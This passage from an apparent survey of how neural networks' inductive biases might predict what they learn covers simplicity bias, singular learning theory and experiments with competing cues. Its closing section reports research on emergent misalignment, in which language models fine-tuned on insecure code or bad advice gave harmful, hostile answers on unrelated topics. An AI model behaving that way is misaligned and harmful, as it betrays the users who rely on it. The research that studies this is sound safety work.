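Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient methods generally shrinks as data accumulates, which would explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. The gap in percentage points did shrink between 30 and 600 images in every case, but gradient descent always stayed at least five points ahead. For SGD with small batches, the gap grew slightly between 300 and 600 images in half of the six cases. The advantage on digits also grew in relative terms, since random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The results make it reasonable to think that typical solutions catch up on large training sets, as the comparison on 10,000 digits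 suggests, but they do not demonstrate it, and they come from networks with two-valued weights, which are unusual.

Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume can be a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the true labels of new examples, which are not part of the network or its training set. They think that when the true function is simple, good solutions have a large volume because of the bias toward simple functions.

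### When the prior survives training

The comparisons so far treat the prior as the main influence and the course of training as a correction. That correction can be large, as Das and colleagues showed in experiments where accuracy depended heavily on the scale of the starting weights. Their networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard size. This should cancel most of the effect of the weights' scale on the function the network computes before training. If it does, the networks with different starting scales had nearly the same prior over functions, and P(f) could not have predicted that they would generalize so differently.

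Das and colleagues attribute the differences to how quickly a training method erases the influence of the starting weights. The number of passes through the data is a poor measure of this. For plain SGD, they propose a clock that advances by η²/b at each step, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. Raising the learning rate tenfold makes this clock run 100 times as fast, while extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes makes it run only about 17 times as long. With batches of 16, the tenfold increase cut the spread in accuracy from 22.8 percentage points to 9.7. With batches of 128, the spread was still 23.8 points after the increase, but adding a penalty on squared weights reduced it to 0.3.

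A penalty on weights adds its own bias, so training that erases the influence of the starting weights is not equivalent to sampling from the prior. Das and colleagues describe the resulting bias as the architecture's prior filtered by training. A forecast based on P(f) therefore also requires a reason to think that the training method leaves the prior mostly intact.

### Is universal induction the explanation?

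Some researchers relate these measurements to a universal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method feeds random bits to a general-purpose computer and uses the probability that it prints a given sequence as the prior probability of that sequence. Sequences with short programs get high probabilities, because each extra bit in a program halves the chance of producing that program at random. This closely resembles the coding-theorem bound. Valle-Pérez and colleagues suggest that neural networks may "intrinsically approximate universal induction", which would connect their success to a general theory of learning. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* raises the same possibility, but leaves open whether the connection is superficial or profound.

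The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the theory can support this use. One problem is that no predictor that a computer can run is universal. For any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Solomonoff's own predictor avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. A computer can run a trained neural network, so the network can resemble Solomonoff's predictor in some respects but cannot be universal.

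Sterkenburg's more important objection is that simplicity may not be what makes Solomonoff's method reliable. The method is equivalent to a weighted average over a list of candidate hypotheses. Such an average eventually predicts about as well as any candidate on the list, whatever the weights are, as long as none is zero. If a candidate has weight w, the average's total loss exceeds the candidate's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where the loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For a weight of one in a million, the difference is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence runs. This guarantee holds whether the weights favour short programs or long ones, so it does not support Occam's razor.

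Defenders can answer that a penalty of 20 bits is very different from one of 20 million bits when data is limited. A learner that gives high weight to simple hypotheses learns quickly if the truth is simple, as the experiments with altered tanh networks showed. But that answer assumes that the functions people want networks to learn are mostly simple in the sense the architecture favours. A network with a strong simplicity bias does no better than one without it when performance is averaged over all possible target functions. The assumption may well be true of many practical tasks, but it does not follow from universal induction.

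It also does not settle the choice of language, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* counts as part of the inductive bias. Sterkenburg adds that the probabilities two general-purpose computers assign to a particular sequence can differ by any factor. The measurements of random networks do not depend on this dispute, since a researcher can count how often a function appears without deciding what simplicity is. The dispute does affect claims about systems that nobody has sampled, because researchers then have to infer P(f) from a description length, and universal induction does not guarantee that the inference is sound.

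### Predicting functions without mechanisms

In favourable cases, the evidence from random networks supports second-grade forecasts, which predict the function's outputs on new inputs. The posterior for the digit task assigned a probability to each likely set of answers, and SGD produced those sets about as often as predicted. But the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. The accuracy bounds and the calculation of learned complexity are closer to the first grade, because they predict overall properties of the function.

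The method cannot reach the higher grades because P(f) adds up all the parameter settings that give the same outputs, so a stored parity table and a running exclusive-or would count towards the same total. The Gaussian process contains no learned representations. To support the premise that training favours short programs inside the network, researchers would have to divide the total among mechanisms. Singular learning theory attempts this by measuring the volume around individual solutions.

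## Singular learning theory and the step from functions to algorithms

Predicting mechanisms requires dividing a function's probability, P(f), among the regions of parameter space that compute the function. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, provides a way to do this. It extends Bayesian statistics to models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function, whereas classical theory assumes one setting per function.

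For example, a network with two weights, a and b, turns an input x into the output ab²x, and the right answer is always 0. The network gives this answer if either a or b is 0. Both solutions compute the same function, so P(f) does not distinguish between them, but they have different probabilities in singular learning theory.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w) over parameter settings w. After n examples, the posterior probability of a setting is proportional to φ(w)e^(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The free energy F of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the integral of φ(w)e^(−nLₙ(w)) over that region. The region's posterior probability is therefore proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

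Watanabe proved that, for large n, the free energy of a small region around a solution is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The first term is the total loss on the n examples, where L is the average loss at the solution. The second term is a penalty for how precisely the weights have to be set. Its coefficient, λ, is the learning coefficient, and the logarithm is natural. The approximation leaves out a constant and terms that grow no faster than log log n.

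The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε gets smaller. The volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the data determine all d parameters and the loss rises quadratically around the minimum, λ is d/2. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss adds nothing to λ, and a direction in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically adds less than ½. Twice λ is therefore an effective number of parameters, with some counted only in part. Researchers call the value of λ at a given solution the local learning coefficient.

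### One function, two learning coefficients

In the two-weight network, suppose the units are such that the extra loss is the square of ab². Near the solution that switches off a, with b held at 1, the extra loss is a². Near the other solution, with a held at 1, it is b⁴, which is much flatter at the bottom. With a million examples, the two solutions compare as follows:

| | Switch off a | Switch off b |
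|---|---|---|
| Extra loss nearby | a² | b⁴ |
| Weights within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum | −0.001 to 0.001 | −0.032 to 0.032 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Penalty λ log n | 6.91 | 3.45 |

Both solutions fit the data perfectly and make identical predictions, but their penalties differ by 3.45. Since e^3.45 is about 32, the posterior favours switching off b by about 32 to 1.

A small difference in fit can cancel this advantage. If the flatter solution had an extra loss of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per example, the extra loss would total 3.45 over a million examples, and the two solutions would be equally probable. With a hundred thousand examples, the flatter solution would still be about 13 times as probable as the other. With ten million, the better-fitting solution would be more than 10¹³ times as probable. When the posterior switches from one region to another like this as n grows, it undergoes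 a phase transition. The switch happens because nL grows in proportion to n, while λ log n grows much more slowly.

The omitted constant can matter too. Suppose the extra loss near the first solution were 0.0001a² instead of a². Its λ would still be ½, but with a million examples the first solution would be about three times as probable as the flatter one. The flatter solution would become more probable only after about 91 million examples. Murfet and Troiani (2026) warn in *Programs as Singularities* that lower-order terms may play a significant role, particularly when the model is a space of programs. A forecaster who knows only that one mechanism has a lower λ can predict that it will be more probable with enough data, but can't predict how much data that will take.

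### Learning coefficients and compression

The penalty λ log n is also a description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-part code, in which a sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the help of that model. The sender has to round the model's weights, and with n examples, precision that changes the loss by much less than 1/n is unnecessary. A solution that occupies a large volume at this tolerance can have a short code word, because coarse rounding is enough to reach it. In the example with n = 1,000,000, a has to be within about 0.001 of its ideal value, which takes about 10 bits, while b has to be within about 0.03, which takes 5.

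Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose average length exceeds the shortest possible by λ log n plus smaller terms. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the source of the data exactly. The result gives the compression argument for mesa-optimizers a measure of length that applies to the weights of a particular architecture, which it had lacked. The architecture acts as the programming language because it determines how much of the weight space a solution takes up, and solutions that take up more get shorter codes.

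They also tested whether estimates of λ are related to how far real language models can be compressed. They used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters and at many points in training. Their compression methods included rounding the weights more coarsely and replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones. Models with higher estimated λ generally tolerated less compression, and for rounding the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is useful support for the estimates because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The results show that λ tracks how much information the weights hold, but two models could hold the same amount and use it quite differently.

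### Turing machines in a smooth space

Murfet and Troiani study Turing machines, a case in which researchers already know the algorithm. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its program is a table of rules that specifies, for each combination of current symbol and internal state, a symbol to write, a new state and a direction to move. One table can't be changed gradually into another, so a loss function on them has no slopes or volumes.

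The construction fills in the space between tables as follows:

1. Replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. An ordinary program is then a corner of the space, where every distribution puts all its weight on one entry.
2. Run the table on a universal machine, which simulates other machines by reading their rules. Whenever the universal machine consults an entry, it draws a fresh sample from that entry's distribution, so it sometimes misreads the program.
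3. Calculate the probability of a right answer on each input. This probability is a polynomial in the coordinates of the space, which gives a smooth loss function.
4. Measure how the loss changes around a program that solves the task. The result is the local geometry of that program, including its λ.

With three symbols and two states, the table has six rules. Each rule has two alternative symbols, one alternative state and two alternative directions, so there are five possible kinds of error per rule and the space has 30 dimensions.

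The curvature of this space depends on which errors matter and on which inputs. For each kind of error i, let gᵢ(x) be the number of places where a single misreading of that kind makes the answer to input x wrong. Murfet and Troiani work with a polynomial that behaves like the loss near a correct program. Its second derivative in directions i and j is twice the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. If two parts of a program handle separate inputs, this average is zero whenever error i belongs to one part and error j to the other, so this division appears as a block of zeros in the matrix of second derivatives.

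The worked example is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine starts in a "reject" state, moves right past each B, and switches to "accept" when it reads an A. The calculation runs the machine for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 kinds of error, 24 never change the answer if they happen only once. Three of the other six cause a mistake only on the string BA, so their effects are proportional to one another and together they contribute one curved direction. The remaining three add one each, for a total of four curved directions out of 30. This does not determine λ, because directions that are flat to second order may still curve at higher orders.

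### Same predictions, different geometry

Two machines that always give the same answers can respond differently to misread rules, and can therefore have different learning coefficients. If the coefficients differ, the ratio of the machines' posterior probabilities grows as a power of n, as it did for the two-weight network. Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, and call this view "structural Bayesianism".

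None of their examples shows two machines for the same task with different values of λ. They compare two machines that detect an A, but only for one kind of error, and the result is ½ for both. The mathematics gives good support for the possibility of such a difference, but the size of the effect for realistic programs is unknown.

A result on error correction suggests that the posterior might favour programs that tolerate errors. If only d kinds of error can occur, and the program still gives the right answer after any C of them, then λ, calculated for those kinds of error, is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 harmless kinds of error in the A-detecting machine, this limit is 6, whereas an ordinary model with 24 parameters would have a λ of 12. Error tolerance can thus lower λ, but a tolerant program is not necessarily a short one, because programmers often achieve tolerance by adding redundant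 steps, although those steps can also go wrong.

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, had earlier related λ to program length. They proved that, for a task on which the machine has N symbols and M states available,

λ ≤ ½(M + N)c,

where c is the smallest product of symbols used and states used in any program that solves the task. A task with a small program therefore has a low λ. The converse does not follow, since a low λ could also come from tolerance to errors. The bound can be loose as well. For a program that uses all three symbols and both states, it gives 15, which is simply half the number of dimensions.

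For the same A-detecting task, a set of noisy programs that all solve it exactly gives a tighter bound. This set has 14 dimensions, so λ is at most ½(30 − 14), or 8. Clift and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling from the posterior. Their estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the maximum string length in the data and the sampler settings, and were all far below the 15 that classical theory would give. They describe the estimates as rough, and some had standard deviations above 2. The estimates are for the task as a whole, so they do not show which of two programs the posterior prefers.

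All these values depend on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognizes part of a program and looks up its result instead of running it, which would hide the internal structure of that part. They think it is probably unreasonable to expect one correct geometry for each program. The choice is less arbitrary for neural networks, because the architecture and its weights are given. But Murfet and Troiani designed their smooth space so that small changes in the parameters correspond to meaningful errors in the computation, and they say that most other smooth spaces of programs would lack such a precise correspondence. Their theorems therefore make it more plausible, but do not prove, that the geometry of a neural network reflects its algorithm.

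### Estimating λ in a trained network

Clift and colleagues estimate λ by treating the posterior as a physical system with a temperature T. They divide the total loss by T before sampling, so a higher temperature allows settings that fit worse. The average total loss then rises linearly with T, with a slope of approximately λ. In the two-weight network, the average of na² is T/2 and the average of nb⁴ is T/4, so the slopes match the earlier values of ½ and ¼.

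Nobody can sample the entire posterior for a large network, so researchers start from trained weights and take a noisy walk around them, with a pull that keeps the walk nearby. They multiply the average rise in loss along the walk by n/log n to estimate the local λ. The estimate depends on settings such as the strength of the pull and the step size, so checks like the comparison with compression in Pythia models are important.

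This method describes a solution that someone has already found. It can show that a trained network has a lower λ than expected, but it can't be used to list the other solutions that training might have found. To use λ before training, a forecaster needs another way to identify the candidate mechanisms and calculate λ for each.

### Phase transitions and stages of development

The toy model of superposition comes closest to meeting this requirement. It is a small network that must compress several features, each usually absent, into a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than features, and then reconstruct them. In 2023, Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the loss in the case of two hidden dimensions. They found that some of its critical points are regular polygons, in which the network represents each of k features as an arrow from the centre to one corner. They could therefore list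 possible internal arrangements from theory, without inspecting trained networks.

Their analysis indicated that the Bayesian posterior moves from one polygon to another as the number of examples grows, in the way the free energy formula predicts. SGD also spent time near these polygons during training, and tended to move from arrangements with high loss and low λ to ones with lower loss and higher λ. Here the theory correctly describes representations, the third grade of prediction, but this success depends on the model being simple enough for its loss to have a formula.

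Researchers have used estimates of λ to detect when language models change during training. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small two-layer transformer and divided training into stages according to how the estimate rose and fell. The stages coincided with changes in the network's behaviour. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, and later developed attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. Wang and colleagues estimated λ for one attention head at a time, with the other weights held fixed, and found that the estimate followed different curves for heads with different roles. Hoogland and colleagues also found stages in a transformer trained on in-context regression, discussed in a later section.

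These studies identified the mechanisms by inspecting the networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) makes the general point that measurements of geometry alone cannot reveal which computation has changed. But a computer can repeat these measurements automatically for every component and every point in training, so researchers could use them to decide where and when to look. That would be useful for monitoring, but it falls short of predicting a mechanism in advance.

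A sudden change in a network's performance can also come from gradual changes in many components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and their total produced the sharp improvement. A transition in the loss or in the λ of a whole network may similarly be the sum of many gradual changes.

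### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who had worked on the comparison between SGD and Bayesian sampling, argued in a 2023 essay, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. One of his objections is that its main results concern the limit of infinite data. With enough data, a learner has seen nearly everything that matters, so good performance is unsurprising. The puzzle is why networks trained on limited data do well on inputs they have not seen.

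He also objects that singular learning theory assumes what most needs explaining, namely that solutions with a low λ generalize well. The theory implies that a Bayesian learner prefers these solutions, but whether they generalize well depends on the parameter-function map, and the theory applies equally to maps for which they do and maps for which they don't.

A lookup table illustrates the objection. Suppose a model stores a separate parameter for every possible input and outputs the square of that parameter. The model is singular, and the free energy formula holds for it. An entry adds ¼ to λ if the right output is 0, because the extra loss is then the fourth power of the parameter, and ½ if the right output is positive. But the model learns nothing about one input from any other, so it can only guess the outputs for inputs that are not in the data.

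Defenders of the theory accept much of this, including that it does not predict in advance that ReLU networks have a stronger simplicity bias than tanh networks. The theory can describe precisely how the two loss landscapes differ, but only after someone has examined them. Their explanation of generalization is a form of the volume hypothesis, with λ as the measure of volume. They can point to the Pythia experiments and the toy model of superposition as cases in which formulas derived for infinite data were a useful guide with finite data.

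This reply weakens the objection about infinite data more than the objection about the parameter-function map. Simple solutions may take up so much of the parameter space in today's architectures because engineers chose those architectures by trial and error for working well, but singular learning theory does not supply that explanation. Skalse's criticism matters less for mechanisms than for generalization, however, because to find out which of two mechanisms a given architecture favours, one can take the parameter-function map as it is and ask which mechanism has the lower free energy.

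Some defenders also suspect that a preference for low λ combines a preference for short programs with a preference for fast ones. One reason is that a slow computation in a feed-forward network uses more layers, as in the maze example, and requires some precision in their weights. If they are right, the compression argument is weaker, because search tends to be short but slow.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

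The free energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas engineers train networks with SGD or a similar method. Mingard and colleagues found close agreement between the two over functions, but this does not establish that they agree over the different mechanisms that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, SGD could start close to a = 0 and stop there, even though the posterior favours switching off b by 32 to 1.

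The word "transition" is used for two different processes. A transition in the posterior happens because the number of examples n grows, whereas training may reuse the same n examples while only the number of steps grows. The stages that Chen and colleagues observed under SGD resemble the Bayesian ones, but no general theorem justifies substituting training time for n. The saddle-to-saddle account explains plateaus and sudden drops in loss without a posterior, so stages alone are not strong evidence for the Bayesian explanation.

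Clift and colleagues treat SGD and sampling as different processes, but suggest that the same obstacle may affect both. With limited data, a region that fits the data imperfectly can have a lower free energy than every correct solution if its λ is small enough. They call such regions siren minima and propose them as a reason attempts to learn programs by gradient descent often get stuck.

The same trade-off applies to search and heuristics. Suppose a bundle of heuristics for solving mazes had a λ lower by 100 than that of an exact search. With n training examples, the posterior would favour the heuristics as long as their extra loss per example was below about (100 log n)/n. This limit would be about 0.0014 with a million examples and 0.00002 with a hundred million. Such a calculation could make the compression argument testable, but it would require values of λ for both mechanisms in a particular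 architecture, an estimate of the constants that the formula omits, and evidence that SGD follows the posterior closely enough for the comparison to matter.

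## Training experiments where two solutions fit the data

To test directly which of two solutions training produces, researchers build training data on which two rules give the same answer to every example, train a network until it fits, and then test it on inputs where the rules give different answers. Suppose every training image shows either a red circle, labelled 1, or a blue square, labelled 2. "Go by colour" and "go by shape" both fit perfectly, so the loss is the same for both. The network's answer to a red square shows which rule it learned. These experiments test forecasts of the second grade, which are about a network's function on new inputs.

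### Colour against shape

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) applied this design to images of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. Each cue had three values, and in the training images each cue alone was enough to determine the label. The test images contained every combination. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on them when colour determines the correct label, and 33.3% when any other cue does. Three quite different architectures, each trained from ten random starts, scored close to 100% for colour. When colour was not among the cues, the networks favoured size.

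Scimeca and colleagues offer the same explanation as the studies of random networks, that cues with short descriptions correspond to more of parameter space. They report that estimates of each cue's Kolmogorov complexity correlate with the networks' preferences, and that solutions based on the preferred cues take up far more of that space. They also ran the test on photographs of faces, where the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. The design can only compare rules that the researchers have thought of, and here the networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled, because none of these cues fully accounted for their accuracy on images where the cues agreed.

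Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a way to predict before training which of two cues a network would rely on more. They took an untrained network with random weights and tested how well a single linear layer could read an object's colour, shape and texture from the activity in its upper layers. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on data in which two of these cues predicted the label equally well. The trained networks relied more on colour than shape, and more on shape than texture, which matched the order in the untrained networks. The cue they relied on less sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The method predicts something about a network's representations, but only which information the hidden activity carries. The evidence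 comes from two pairs of cues, so the agreement could easily be luck, although the same order held in both architectures they tried.

A maze experiment shows that labels such as "colour" and "shape" can misdescribe what an agent has learned. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, apparently because it had learned to look for a colour and not a shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze with over 1,000 agents. They varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

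The likely reason is that the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue grids of numbers. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either grid. An agent that uses the red grid can't see a green line and heads for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by having agents choose between a red line and a green one on a black background, and the agents split roughly evenly. This choice accounted for about 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of what looked like a preference for colour or shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which could change with the seed alone. Some agents fitted neither explanation. For example, one of 512 agents trained to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, although it navigated as well as the rest.

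### Using only the simpler cue

Researchers need a measure of complexity to say in advance which cue is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue's complexity as the fewest straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that cue alone allows. One piece is enough if all the positive examples have high values of some coordinate and all the negative ones have low values. If the classes alternate in five slabs along the coordinate, the boundary needs four pieces.

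Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple cue and many slab cues, each of which perfectly predicted the label. To see which cues a network used, they shuffled the values of some cues among the test examples, breaking their connection with the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab cues had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The same happened with images that had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other. Several standard image networks made no use of the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. For a simplified version of the slab data, Shah and colleagues also proved that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer puts almost all its weight on the simple cue.

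This preference conflicts with the preference for wide margins. A classifier that combined all the cues would keep the examples much further from its boundary than one that used a single cue. The margin theorem for nonlinear networks is too weak to rule out the single-cue solution, but someone who took "simple" to mean "wide margin" would have predicted the wrong function here.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue less accurate than the slab cues. It carried no information on a tenth of the examples, so a network that relied on it alone could reach only 95% accuracy, while each slab cue still allowed 100%. The networks kept using the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. They had fitted over 98% of the training examples, so they apparently memorized many of those where the simple cue failed instead of learning a slab rule that would have classified them correctly.

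The measure works because Shah and colleagues built the cues to suit it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies had to use partly artificial data because they lacked a general definition of a feature. The paper defines a feature rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

Training also tends to find simple rules first. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain at each point in training. They measured how much information the network's answers give about the labels, and how much of that information disappears once the linear classifier's answers are known. In the first phase of training, almost all of it disappears. On one task with small photographs, the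 linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information at the end of this phase, while a random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for only 31%. The network kept what it learned in this phase even as it went on to fit every training example, which may help explain why it still generalized.

Nakkiran and colleagues did not propose a measure of complexity for the later phases, so their claim of "increasing complexity" was precise only for the linear stage. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposed one, called leap complexity, which describes the extent to which a function can be learned in successive steps. The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of the number of input variables, with an exponent set by the largest leap, and proves a version of this for two-layer networks under technical assumptions.

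### A two-part code

None of these experiments shows how much better a complex rule has to be before training finds it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this with a two-part code, the kind that Urdshals and colleagues used to relate the learning coefficient to compression. Here the receiver already has the inputs x, so the sender transmits only the model and then the labels y. The total length of the message for a model p is

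L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y|x),

where L(p) is the description length of the model in bits and the sum runs over the N training examples. A label to which the model gave probability ½ costs one bit, and a label it was certain of costs nothing. L(p) is a fixed cost, while the cost of the labels grows in proportion to N. Marty and colleagues predict that a network trained on N examples will use whichever rule gives the shortest total message.

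To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while the full rule takes 200 bits and leaves 0.1. For N examples, the totals are 10 + 0.5N and 200 + 0.1N bits, which are equal at N = 475. A third option is to use no rule and send every label at one bit each.

| Training examples | List every label | Shortcut | Full rule |
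|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 15 bits | 201 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 60 bits | 210 bits |
| 475 | 475 bits | 247.5 bits | 247.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 510 bits | 300 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 5,010 bits | 1,200 bits |

With fewer than 20 examples, listing the labels, which corresponds to memorizing them, gives the shortest total description. The shortcut gives the shortest from there up to 475 examples, and the full rule does after that. If the full rule took 400 bits to describe, the shortcut would remain shortest up to 975 examples. If the two rules left equal errors, the full rule would never give a shorter description than the shortcut, regardless of the amount of data. This condition holds in the experiments with equally predictive cues, so on this account the networks would be expected to rely on the simpler cue as completely as they did.

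The trade-off resembles the one in the free energy formula, except that the formula's penalty for complexity is λ log n instead of a fixed number of bits. The trade-off applies to search and heuristics in the same way.

### Predicting when networks change cues

L(p) would ideally be a Kolmogorov complexity, but Marty and colleagues substitute a measure of how quickly a network learns. To calculate it for a cue, they shuffle everything else in the training images so that only that cue is informative. They train a new network on a small set of these images, measure its loss on the next block of examples, add that block to the training set, and repeat with another new network. L(p) is the total loss in excess of the fully trained network's loss. If the excess were 0.5 bits on each of 100 examples, 0.1 bits on each of the next 500 and zero after that, L(p) would be 50 + 50 = 100 bits.

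A cue is simple by this measure if a network with the given architecture and optimizer can learn it from few examples. Simplicity therefore depends on the learning method, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. But a forecaster has to train many networks on each cue to find out how many examples it requires.

Marty and colleagues tested the predictions on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. In the first scenario, the digit's shape always predicted the correct answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Colour alone therefore leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

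In the second scenario, shape was the simpler but less accurate cue. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network relying on shape could be right at most 85% of the time. They also divided the images into two equal groups. In one group, red digits had the label 1 and green digits the label 0. The other group reversed the colours, so colour alone was useless. A watermark along one edge of each image identified its group, so the watermark and colour together determined the label exactly. But each group had 50 different watermarks, so using this rule meant learning 100 arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, the networks first came to rely on shape and then switched to the watermarks, so a medium-sized training set was best for producing a network that recognizes digits.

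They then varied the accuracy of the cues and the number of watermarks, and compared the training-set sizes at which the code predicted that networks would change cues with the sizes at which they did. The predicted and actual sizes were close, with a correlation of 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the networks changed gradually, whereas the code predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their list of candidate models, which includes only models that use a single type of cue.

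This is among the best evidence that description length can predict what a network learns. The researchers measured each cue separately and correctly predicted what would happen when the cues competed. That success is not guaranteed just because networks learn what is easy to learn. But the predictions cover only which cue affects the outputs. A network that relies on watermarks might store them in many ways, which the code does not distinguish. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, because the measurements need so much computation.

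It is less clear whether the account covers the noisy cue that Shah and colleagues used. A cue that is uninformative on a tenth of the examples adds about 0.1 bits per example to the description, so networks should prefer a slab rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe after about 10,000 examples. Their networks kept using the noisy cue, even though the training set was large enough for them to learn the slabs perfectly when that cue was absent. Nobody has measured how many bits the slab rule takes to describe in those networks, so the result may not contradict the account. Alternatively, the simple cue may interfere with learning the complex one, which measuring each cue separately would not detect.

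### Same data, different generalization

Predicting a network's solution from simplicity also requires different training runs to reach the same solution. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, an already trained language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a new task) in 100 separate runs to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the runs used the same data and started with the same BERT weights. They differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the examples.

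On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other made of the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs.

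McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that the model is equally likely to reach, so small random differences in training determine where it ends up. A stronger inductive bias would make the outcome more consistent. If they are right, the simplicity bias in this setting was too weak to determine how the model treats word order. But average accuracy on the swapped sentences was only 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most runs relied heavily on the shortcut, and even the best did only modestly better than chance. Performance was also reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of test sentence. A forecaster who expected models to favor the shortcut would usually have been right, but would have misjudged how strongly any particular run relied on it.

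The runs that generalized well also differed from the others in their weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, with higher loss between them. Dividing the 100 models by basin gave essentially the same groups as dividing them by behaviour. This makes it less likely that the models differ only superficially, but we can't tell from a model's basin which steps it uses to compare two sentences.

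Path dependence also varies with the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. After removing the variation due to the limited number of test examples, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller model, and their runs still differed on unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that stable accuracy on familiar inputs is poor evidence of stable behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

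### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model that had already received safety training on examples of insecure code. Two solutions again fit the data. A narrow solution writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, while a general solution misbehaves in many situations. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers even to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this general outcome emergent misalignment.

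In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues created other narrow datasets that have the same effect. In the later paper *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models were fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. When asked about subjects outside their training, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Most of their answers were not misaligned, so neither solution describes them perfectly. Some critics object to calling the effect broad. They say that bad advice spreads easily to other requests for advice, but that insecure code affects ordinary conversation less.

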